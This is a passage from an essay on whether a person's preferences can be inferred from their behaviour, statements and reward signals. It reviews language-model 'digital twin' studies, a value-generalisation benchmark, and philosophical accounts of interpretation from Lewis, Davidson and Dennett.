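Suppose some parents encourage their children to try everything, and others encourage nothing. The first group's children grow up to enjoy hiking, gambling and strange food, while the second group's enjoy none of them. Across the population, a single variable, upbringing, explains why the three tastes go together, and it can be inferred from any one of them. But within each adult, the three tastes could now be independent. If an adult who enjoys all three lost her taste for gambling, she might go on hiking as before, and a machine that had learned from the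 population would wrongly predict that she would stop.

Two measures can even be related in one direction across people and in the opposite direction within each person. People who drink a lot of tea might be calmer on average than people who drink little, while each of them drinks more tea on stressful days. Someone who knew only the comparison between people would wrongly infer that a person drinking more tea than usual was having a calm day.

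Low correlations can also mislead, because a comparison between people misses any preference that everyone shares, such as the wish not to be burned. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* describes a similar problem with laboratory tasks. Psychologists designed many of them to produce the same effect in nearly everybody, which makes them poor at telling people apart. But this is unlikely to fully explain the low correlations for the risk tasks, since scores on those tasks varied between people about as much, relative to the average, as scores on questionnaires did.

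*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a survey in which over 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions and later repeated some of them. Their second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of about 82%. This doesn't necessarily show that the survey captured what sets each person apart, because people will also match their earlier answers on questions that nearly everybody answers the same way.

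*Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) reports a 2020 study that asked 2,266 people each day to divide money between earlier and later dates. Their patience and caution changed from day to day, partly with the number of people in hospital with COVID-19, although averages for the whole group looked stable. At least some of what a retest would count as error was therefore a real response to events, and averaging over the year would have hidden it. The same people's answers to simpler questions about risk and patience did not change at all.

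## How well models predict a person's unseen choices

A correlation compares one score with another, so it can miss a preference that shows only in a combination of answers. A language model can base a prediction on hundreds of a person's answers or on the transcript of a long interview. Researchers have used such models to test whether one part of a person's record predicts another part that the model was not given.

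### What a successful prediction shows

Suppose a model gives each of Marta's February orders a 50% chance of being tea without her January orders, and a 90% chance with them. If both figures are accurate, January carries about half a bit of information about each February order. In general, two parts of a record share

I(X1; X2) = H(X2) − H(X2|X1)

bits of information, and researchers estimate the two terms by comparing predictions of X2 made without X1 and with it. A failed prediction is weaker evidence than a successful one. Perhaps the two parts share nothing, or perhaps the model missed what they share.

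Prediction can therefore test for redundancy, but even perfect prediction wouldn't reveal what Marta wants. A model that predicted everything she would ever do would capture only her whole policy, and the impossibility theorem holds even when the observer knows that policy.

### A person's ratings in a short description

A model can predict a person's choices well from many details without isolating anything that looks like a preference. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to condense the useful details into a short description in plain English. One language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads some of a person's ratings, such as which comments the person found hateful, and writes a "value profile" describing values that might explain them. A second, smaller model, Gemma 2, receives the profile and a new item, but not the original ratings,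 and gives a probability for each rating the person might choose. The researchers trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

For comparison, they trained other versions of the second model with the raw ratings, with demographic facts, and with no information about the person. They define the usable information in a description as how much it lowers the average prediction loss compared with having none. If the loss were 1 bit with no information, 0.8 with the raw ratings and 0.85 with a profile, the profile would keep 0.15 of the 0.2 usable bits, or 75%.

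The profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in each of four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic conversations with chatbots, and moral judgments. In the moral judgments dataset, each "rater" was a single value, right, or duty rather than a person. Demographic facts generally added little, except in the survey of political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did at least as well as a profile.

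Much of the information was also coarse. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters into two groups and gave each group one profile, the profiles still kept 51% of the usable information about political opinions and 60% about toxicity. One political group was mostly liberal and the other mostly conservative, although the method had no access to anyone's politics. The toxicity groups differed in how easily they took offense. This looks like the favorable case for natural latents, in which people fall into a few types. Hate speech and moral judgments fit this pattern much less well.

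These results are good evidence that a person's ratings of one kind are partly redundant. For a profile to be a natural latent, though, two separate halves of someone's ratings would have to produce profiles with nearly the same content. Sorensen and colleagues leave to future work how much a profile depends on which ratings go into it. The 70% is also a share of what the raw ratings provided, which may be a small part of what there is to know about the person.

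The profiles' English labels, such as a strong belief in individual liberty, do not solve the problem of direction, because the first model supplied them from its own assumptions about why people give the ratings they do. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. For example, someone who marks every insult as toxic may care about other people's feelings, or may be giving the answer that the researchers seem to want. In a further test, Gemini was 80% to 96% accurate at matching profiles to the predictions made from them, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the second model uses the words in roughly their ordinary sense, but not that they correctly describe the rater.

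### A value and a feature that always occur together

Suppose every tea Marta has ordered came in a porcelain cup, and every coffee she turned down came in a paper cup. She is now offered tea in paper or coffee in porcelain. Her past orders fit a taste for tea and a taste for porcelain equally well.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models predict a user's choice when the user's earlier choices fit two different preferences. In one scenario, a user chooses between two AI tools for reviewing contracts. One tool avoids harming people and adapts to the user, while the other corrects its past errors and always works the same way. In every example given to the model, the user picks the harmless and adaptive tool. The test question then offers a harmless tool that never adapts and an error-correcting tool that does. Avoiding harm counts as a deep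 value and adaptiveness as a shallow preference, a distinction that Ashkinaze and colleagues checked with human raters.

Nine models, including versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, followed the value in only 30% of the tests, where chance would be 50%. Each model scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figure may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

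A model that had learned nothing from the examples would score about 50%, not 30%. The models had found what the user's choices had in common, but they usually predicted the new choice from the surface feature instead of the value. Within the examples, the value and the surface feature each determine the other, so in natural latent theory they are the same variable up to relabeling. The models' reliance on the surface feature therefore didn't come from evidence about the user. More examples of the same kind can't separate the two, and the models scored 31% with five examples and 30% with forty.

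It isn't clear that the models were wrong. The user is invented, so there is no fact about what this user wants, and someone could care more about an adaptive tool than about a harmless one. Ashkinaze and colleagues grant that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that a perfect correlation is a worst case. Their checks with people don't settle the question, because participants predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time only after being told which value the user favored.

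The models' scores with explicit instructions look more like a real failure. Telling the models to generalize the underlying value raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, because their written reasoning was often about the surface features. When Ashkinaze and colleagues named the values, the models accurately identified which option matched each one, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value from the choices. An observer of Marta could avoid this difficulty by offering her tea in a paper cup, but only if the observer had already thought that the cup might explain her choices.

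### Models of named people

The contract user is imaginary, but researchers have also modeled real people and compared the predictions with those people's later answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o and instructed it to answer as that person would.

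The participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. People don't repeat all of their answers, so Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by the accuracy with which participants repeated their own. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model predicted people's answers as well as they repeated them. In a 2026 revision, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5, added each person's other survey answers to the interview, and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview script.

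*Twin-2K-500* describes the other large project of this kind, which built "digital twins" from participants' survey answers rather than interviews. GPT-4.1-mini received each person's answers and predicted how that person had responded in 16 experiments on judgment and decision-making and in a study of purchases at different prices. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) later compared these twins with a method that uses no information about the person and predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question.

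| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted | Accuracy (%) | People repeating themselves (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, GPT-4o | General Social Survey | 68.9 | 81.3 | 0.85 |
| Interview, Claude Opus 5.5 | General Social Survey | 69.4 | 79.5 | 0.87 |
| Interview and surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 | General Social Survey | 72.8 | 79.5 | 0.92 |
| Five demographic facts, Claude Opus 5.5 | General Social Survey | 60.4 | 79.5 | 0.76 |
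| Survey answers, GPT-4.1-mini | Experiments and purchases | 71.7 | 81.7 | 0.88 |
| Other people's average answer | Experiments and purchases | 75.6 | 81.6 | 0.93 |

The interviews clearly helped the model predict answers to the General Social Survey, but not all of this success concerns preferences. Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. In one of their examples, a participant mentions being enrolled in school. The model can correctly infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, but this has nothing to do with what the student wants.

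### Predicting everybody and predicting somebody

The average answer beat the digital twins, even though it uses no information about the individual. A high ratio is easy to reach on questions that most people answer alike. If 80% of people prefer tea at breakfast, and people repeat their own answer 85% of the time, predicting tea for everyone gives a ratio of 0.94 (0.80/0.85).

Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and examined only how far each person departed from it. They used questions that participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in these departures was stable, which left plenty for a model to predict, but the twins' predictions accounted for only 5.3% of the variation. Assuming normal distributions, a twin's prediction shares about 0.04 bits of information with the person's answer, while the person's own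 earlier answer to the same question shares about 0.34 bits.

Most of the stable variation was specific to individual questions. Some people's tendency to give higher answers than others to all questions explained only 6 of the 61 percentage points. The other 55 came from differences like liking jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Similarly, Marta's playlists didn't reveal her taste in food.

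Part of the shortfall comes from the models. Ahn and colleagues also fitted an ordinary regression to the same survey records. It accounted for 15.4% of the variation, nearly three times as much as the twins, but unlike them it was trained on other participants' answers to the questions it was predicting. The regression still left most of the stable variation unexplained. The twins did best when the survey questions were closely related to the one being predicted. On ten questions about support for particular policies, they recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variation, compared with 0.4 on the other 29 questions.

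Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. The same participants took part in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and the researchers compared 164 outcomes with the predictions of twins built on GPT-4.1. The correlation across people between predicted and actual outcomes averaged 0.20, or about 0.03 bits of information. Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.15. The full twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model with no personal information and 0.63 for random answers. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

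Other recent work reports similar results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that many models, when asked for a person's personality scores, give answers close to the population average, so their low average error is weak evidence that they can predict an individual's scores. Psych-201 is a large test of how well models match human behavior. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, in this test, describing a person to an ordinary chat model didn't improve its predictions of that person.

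Park and colleagues' 2026 results are more encouraging. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only demographic facts, its predictions matched the person's answers 61% of the time and those of a version of itself given no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and the surveys, its predictions matched the person's answers 73% of the time and the uninformed version's 64%. So a rich enough record can shift a strong model's predictions from generic answers towards the individual's. A conventional classifier trained on people's survey answers did about as well, at 72.6%, which suggests that much of the useful information was easy to extract. Unlike Claude, the classifier needed hundreds of other people's answers to each question.

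### From statements to choices

The participants in Park and colleagues' study also played five games for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger or deciding how much to contribute to a common pot. The interviews and surveys barely helped predict their choices in these games. No version of Claude Opus 5.5 had a smaller typical error than a prediction that everyone would make the average choice.

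The 2024 paper reported a correlation of 0.66 for the games. This was calculated between each person's five choices and the model's five, so it mostly reflected knowledge of which games lead people in general to give more. The correlation within a single game measures whether the model can tell who will give more than others. It averaged 0.11 for Claude with the interview and the surveys, compared with 0.44 for people's own choices two weeks apart. These correspond to about 0.01 and 0.16 bits. Correcting for noise in the choices raised the correlation for the interviews alone only from 0.11 to 0.19.

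One explanation is that people's statements contain too little information about their choices. People's questionnaire answers correlate very weakly with their behavior in tasks, which limits how well any model can predict choices from statements. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

The models also choose more sensibly than the people they are predicting. In the games, Claude's choices were on average closer to the ones that would earn the most money than people's were, and the interviews and surveys did not correct this. The digital twins in *Twin-2K-500* had the same tendency. In one experiment, participants imagined a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it and a vaccine against it that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins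 did. In a task where people had to guess a series of random outcomes, the twins always used the best strategy, which only about 30% of the people chose. Given a choice between two gambles, all the twins took the safer one, while the people were split.

A person's refusal of the vaccine doesn't show whether their twin has the wrong planner or the wrong reward function. The person may be reasoning badly, in which case the twin could have the right preferences and too good a planner. Or they may care more about not causing a death by their own action than about avoiding one from disease, in which case the twin's reward function is wrong.

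Training on people's choices didn't fix the problem. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' responses, its errors in the games fell, but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. It also became too generous. In the trust game, where players decide how much money to send to a partner who may return some of it, the model sent 90% on average, while the participants sent 68%.

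### Predicting behavior from behavior

If people's statements predict their choices poorly, a record of their earlier choices may predict them better. Park and colleagues propose adding observed behavior to the interviews, and cite work in which a model accurately predicted someone's later behavior from a record of their everyday computer use. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a dataset for this purpose, with over 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people. The model must predict each user's next action from everything that user has done so far.

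This test splits the data by occasion, where redundancy is easiest to find, so the predictions could become very accurate. But a model could correctly predict every night that someone will open a video app at midnight, whether they look forward to the videos or go to bed wishing they had stopped.

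## Evidence from how people attribute wants to themselves and others

A stranger who sees Marta order tea will almost always conclude that she wants tea, and other strangers will agree. Nobody concludes that she hates tea and keeps failing to avoid it. People also correct such judgments about themselves, as when someone tries X, is disappointed, and says "I thought I wanted X." Behavior alone fits every reward function, so people must also be relying on private evidence or on assumptions they bring to what they see.

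### Finding out what one wants

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell take remarks like "I thought I wanted X" as the simplest evidence that people don't usually know their own values. Someone who says this is saying that she was wrong about what she wanted. If her urges had merely changed, she could say that she used to feel like doing one thing and now feels like another. She can be wrong only if her belief was about something. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people have a mental map of their own values and correct it as evidence comes in.

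Facts about the world don't seem to determine what anyone should value, so it isn't obvious what could count as evidence about a person's values. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the evidence consists of reward signals, which are the brain's responses, such as pleasure and disgust. On their account, a person's values are whatever consistent valuation best explains those signals. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* compares values in this sense to a "squirgle", a strange object shown in a computer-generated video. No squirgle exists, but a viewer can still predict that a shiny spot will reappear when it turns round again, and can discover a scratch on it.

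The comparison gives a way to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. If a person's signals are consistently different before and after having a child, her values have changed. If someone who thought he wanted power feels squeamish about trampling on others to get it, and realizes he would have felt this way at any time, he was wrong about his values. A commenter objected that rats dislike very salty food until they are short of salt and then like it, though they seem to value a healthy balance throughout. The reply was that values change only if two valuations compress the signals better than one, so a single valuation of balance could account for the signals in both periods.

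People's remarks about themselves are weaker evidence than Wentworth and Lorell suggest. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended choices they hadn't made. Someone who reports a discovery about her own wants may similarly be making it up as she speaks, while sincerely believing it.

### How to discount a disgust reaction

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a diner who enjoys escamoles until learning that they are ant larvae. Someone then mentions that escamoles are very healthy. Because the diner already values health, this ordinary belief about food raises the diner's estimate of the dish again without any new reward signal.

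Some made-up numbers show how the diner can also explain away part of the disgust. Suppose that after tasting the dish, the diner sees a 20% chance that eating it goes against their values. If it does, news of the larvae is certain to cause disgust. If it doesn't, the disgust could still come from an automatic aversion to insects. The diner thinks there is a 30% chance of having this aversion, and that it would produce disgust 80% of the time. Feeling disgust then raises the 20% to

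0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.51.

On reflection, the diner becomes certain of having the aversion. The figure falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.24.

The diner may still feel disgusted, but the feeling is now very little evidence about their values.

A commenter in *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, a discussion of the essay, described a sadist who feels good when hurting people but avoids doing it, and suggested that the sadist might value hurting people but value other things more. The reply was that explaining away means something different: the sadist knows that a built-in response would produce the pleasure anyway, and so becomes less confident of valuing others' pain at all. Both descriptions fit the same pleasure and restraint, but someone who wanted to help might act differently depending on which was right. A harmless substitute would be worth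 finding if the commenter is right, because the sadist loses something by holding back, but there may be nothing to replace if the reply is right.

### Signals in place of behavior

When another commenter described values as after-the-fact summaries of behavior, Wentworth answered that values summarize rewards and help produce the behavior. On this account, a person's statements and choices are only proxies for her values.

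Wentworth and Lorell grant that the account is also an empirical claim that could fail, but they report no test of it. To test it, a researcher would need a long record of the reward signals in one person's brain, and would have to check whether a single valuation made the record much shorter to describe. To show that the person's values were a natural latent over the signals, the researcher would also have to find that each of two separate stretches of the record revealed the same valuation, because a valuation could compress a lifetime of signals without being recoverable from any one year.

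Looking at signals inside the head instead of behavior doesn't avoid the impossibility result either. Any valuation fits any record of signals, given a suitable account of how values produce signals. In the escamole example, the built-in aversion takes the role the planner had before. An observer who can see the signals still has to decide which reflect the person's values and which come from something else.

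Another commenter imagined someone who loses all reward signals but has a device for programming them back in. If this person restored the old signals, their values would determine the signals, not the other way round. Wentworth compared this to a messaging company that loses its database and rebuilds it from temporary copies. The database is still the normal source of the messages, and people likewise normally get their values from reward signals, even if they keep copies elsewhere.

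The philosopher Sara Aronowitz gives a different reason to doubt that reward contains everything a person values in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024). In one example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist who sincerely rejects the dietary laws. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat something else, even with the same tastes. Aronowitz argues that some of Masha's old values survive in how she divides up her options. If that is right, an observer with a perfect record of Masha's feelings about each lunch would still miss part of what she values.

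### Urges that people disown

Wentworth and Lorell treat drugs much as they treat disgust. If half of the television screen turns solid blue during the video, the viewer concludes that the set is faulty, not that half of the squirgle has become a blue square. Someone who feels a drug rush can likewise conclude that the drug is interfering with the signals and that their values haven't changed.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected, in the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, that some people say they love the drug. He attributes the difference to how people feel about the idea of themselves pursuing it. People who like the idea say that they want the drug, and they make plans to get more. People who dislike it, perhaps for social reasons, describe the same urge as an intrusion from outside. Byrnes also describes someone who takes an allergy pill and gets more and more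 tired. At first she may blame the pill, but eventually she gives up on her work and her resolutions and just wants to sleep. The pill acts on her in the same way throughout, but she comes to see the tiredness as her own wish instead of something foreign.

The reply was that Byrnes's description is compatible with the theory. People's models of the world include themselves, so the drug and the idea of taking it can produce different signals, and the brain can estimate a value for each. In another exchange, Wentworth added that if something is truly valuable, both it and the idea of pursuing it should feel good. When only one does, a person has reason to suspect that a drug is distorting the signals, or that friends are encouraging something that isn't good for them.

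With this reply, the theory can describe both the person who loves the drug and the person who disowns it. But a mismatch shows only that something is wrong, not which feeling to trust. An addict who is ashamed of wanting heroin has the same mismatch as a teenager who has learned to be ashamed of a harmless pleasure, yet most people would say to trust the addict's shame over the urge, but not the teenager's. That judgment depends on a view about what is worth wanting, which they can't get from the signals.

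### Why do people agree?

Private signals can't explain why strangers agree about Marta, because none of them can feel what she feels. Wentworth takes a related kind of agreement as evidence that wanting is a natural abstraction, which is roughly a concept that nearly any capable observer of the world would find useful and learn. He can talk about what people want without defining it, and others seem to know what he means. When a critic told him that psychologists invented "human values" in the mid-20th century as one of many ways to describe the mind, he answered that people have wanted things, and recognized that others want things, for far longer.

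Armstrong and Mindermann, by contrast, take agreement as evidence of shared normative assumptions. Their evidence is that people make similar judgments about particular individuals, while Wentworth's is that people understand each other when they talk about wanting. Two people could share the concept of wanting completely and still disagree about whether Marta wants tea. Even the shared concept has unclear boundaries. Wentworth's critic said that someone who is fasting wants to eat but has decided not to, and that a robot should respect the decision. Wentworth replied that the two of them were using the word "want" differently but were trying to point to the same thing.

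People's judgments of rationality vary more than their judgments about tea, which supports Armstrong and Mindermann's reading. The psychologist Joan Miller compared American and Indian explanations of behavior and attributed the differences to cultural ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in information or experience.

The Allais paradox, the puzzle about gambles that divided people, shows how observers who disagree about what is rational can attribute different wants to a person after seeing the same choices. In a common version, someone first chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No way of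 valuing the three outcomes (nothing, $1 million and $5 million) makes both choices maximize expected value. An observer who thinks this pair of choices is irrational will attribute it to her planner. One who thinks it is reasonable will include a liking for certainty in her reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that researchers discovered many biases only recently and that people are partly blind to their own. So people's shared assumptions probably work well in simple cases, like a woman ordering tea, but are little help in telling a bias from a want.

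### What could separate the two readings

More agreement among humans won't settle the dispute, because humans share both a world and a kind of brain. A better test would use an observer that shares our world but not our kind of brain. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a discussion of how AI systems might represent the world, includes one contributor's prediction that an AI's concepts would partly match ours for things like electrons but would match less well for concepts related to actions. Wants are closely tied to actions. If a system that had learned only to predict people's behavior contained a variable that matched human judgments of what they want, that would strongly support Wentworth's reading.

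Such a system would have to learn without training on what people write about wants. Today's language models are trained on a huge number of human judgments about what other people want, so if their outputs match our judgments, they may only have learned our assumptions. The system would also need access to the same observations as people. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that, for any concept, one could probably prevent a system from forming it by giving the system different senses. A system that couldn't detect tone of voice might miss some wants for that reason alone. Even a perfect match wouldn't show which value of the variable meant wanting and which meant avoiding.

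To test Armstrong and Mindermann's reading more directly, a researcher could write reward functions for simulated characters, give some characters human-like planners and others strange ones, and ask people from several cultures what each character wants. If people agreed about the strange characters but were wrong, their agreement would have to come from shared assumptions. If they did much worse than chance on characters who work against their own rewards, that would also show that people assume characters act to get what they want.

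### Charity as an assumption

Philosophers discussed assumptions of this kind decades before anyone wrote about planners and reward functions. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks what determines his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. We would then know more than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because these facts include everything in Karl's brain. Lewis proposes several principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy. The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The principle of charity requires that he should believe and desire roughly what he ought to, by our standards, given the life he has led.

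Lewis later explained, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), why an interpretation needs to do more than give someone good reasons for their behavior. An interpreter can misdescribe a person's desires and then misdescribe their beliefs to compensate. Marta might be said to want a saucer of mud and to believe that ordering tea will get her one. This interpretation fits her orders as well as the obvious one does and gives her a good reason to place them. It has the same structure as a degenerate planner–reward pair, with odd beliefs in place of an odd planner. The principle of charity excludes it because nothing in Marta's life would lead a reasonable person to want mud or to expect it from a waiter.

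Lewis thought his principles left only one interpretation, but he offered this as a creed, not a proof. If someone showed that all the known principles allowed two perfect but different interpretations, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

Donald Davidson held that interpreting people requires charity, the assumption that they are right about most things. In one of his examples, a friend watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat differ in where the smaller mast stands, so the friend may have misjudged its position, or he may use "yawl" for both. His remark fits either explanation, and an interpreter can work out what he means only by assuming that he is right about most things. Davidson argued that this assumption can't turn out to be false, because if we can't interpret a creature as mostly consistent and mostly right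 by our own standards, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all. He later extended the argument from beliefs to desires and values.

Charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. It also determines the direction of a preference. If a woman had failed every day of her life to get the coffee she supposedly wanted, Davidson would see no reason to say that she wanted it. But charity relies on the interpreter's own standards, so Americans and Indians, or people on opposite sides of the Allais paradox, may apply it differently. It also gives the wrong answer for the tea company employees who order and praise tea but prefer coffee.

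### A model of how people do it

Psychologists have built a similar assumption into a model that they can test. Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed, supposes that observers expect people to act more or less rationally on their beliefs and desires, and reason backwards from what people do:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire).

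In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. Suppose shoppers confuse the two cans one time in twenty. If an observer initially thinks Ben is equally likely to want either fish, the probability that he wants anchovies rises to 95%. If Ben has complained about anchovies for years and the observer starts at 1%, the probability rises only to 16%, and the observer should conclude that Ben probably picked up the wrong can.

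In one experiment on the model, people watched a cartoon student walk past a food truck, look round a corner, find a second truck there and go back to the first. They tended to infer that he had been hoping for a third truck that wasn't there that day. The model's inferences were close to people's average judgments, even though the student never went near the truck they thought he wanted.

These results describe the assumptions people make but don't show that those assumptions are correct. Under the model, people pursue what they want, so an observer who used it on Marta's reversed twin would get every preference backwards. Some of this assumption seems to be in place very early. In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-old babies a character that crossed harder obstacles to reach one goal than another. The babies' looking times suggested that they then expected the character to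 choose the goal it had worked harder for. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people don't get their assumptions from observation alone, though ten-month-olds have already watched a lot of behavior.

People can also attribute wants to someone whose behavior they have never seen. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is highly confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The inference starts from other wants, such as staying healthy. De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. Suppose that catching flu is worth −10 to Miriam, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes that a vaccine would cut her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. If being vaccinated is worth nothing in itself, its value to her is

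(−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5.

An observer who sees Miriam get the flu vaccine can infer that she dislikes flu, and so predict that she would also avoid a colleague who has it. A method that only attached a reward to being vaccinated could not make this prediction. One underlying want can therefore affect several kinds of behavior through its connections to other wants, as redundancy requires.

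De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are much more predictable than many AI researchers think. That seems right for wants that follow from the desire for health and safety, which nearly everyone shares, but less convincing for the individual tastes that the digital twins mostly failed to predict. The method also depends on what people believe. Someone may want to smoke only because she wrongly thinks it is harmless, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help her smoke.

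### Too many good descriptions

If Wentworth is right that capable observers will find concepts of wanting in the world, they may find several. In *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022), the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner argues that people talk about one another in many ways, and that more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, nearly all of them probably are, and they may even blend into one another. The structure of the world would then rule out most candidate concepts of what people want, but someone would still have to choose carefully among the rest.

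Byrnes and Wentworth disagree about which wants count as values. Byrnes imagines asking a person who is still in bed long after the alarm whether staying there accords with their values. The person will say no, but clearly has some desire to stay. Byrnes therefore separates desires, which motivate people, from values, which people also like to see themselves pursuing. He would be happy for an AI to stop his nose from itching instead of scratching it, but if he really wanted children, he wouldn't accept an AI removing that wish. Wentworth counts even scratching an itch as a value, though perhaps a minor one. Both concepts are clear enough to use, but they would sometimes lead a machine to different decisions about whether to wake the person.

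The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only implies that natural latents over the same observables carry the same information, and the competing concepts can rest on different observables. A person's desires might be a natural latent over what gets them to act, and their values in Byrnes's sense a natural latent over what they approve of on reflection. Steiner's problem is then to choose which observables to use.

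According to a published reply to Steiner, some concepts are more natural than others because a wider range of efficient learners would form them. The most natural would be a minimal concept that captures what the various concepts of human values have in common. When a commenter asked what this concept could be used for, the author answered, without giving an argument, that it would be a safe goal for a powerful AI. The various concepts might also have very little in common. If Marta enjoys coffee, has decided to give it up and still orders it most mornings, her feelings, decision and orders don't all indicate the same thing about whether she wants coffee.

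In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett holds that a pattern in data is real if there is a more efficient description of the data than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Beliefs and desires are real in this sense because attributing them lets us predict what people will do without tracking every particle in their bodies. This is very close to Wentworth and Lorell's test for values, but Dennett applies it to behavior and accepts that more than one pattern can pass, so there may be no single right description.

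Dennett imagines two observers who look at the same noisy picture and see different patterns in it, each treating as noise some of what the other treats as pattern. Two people could disagree similarly about Marta. One says she likes tea and is sometimes polite, while the other says she likes to please people and sometimes indulges a taste for tea. Each accepts some exceptions, but different ones. Dennett thought that two such accounts could even differ in some of their predictions without any deeper fact making one of them correct. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't settle such a disagreement, because it covers only observers who make the same predictions.
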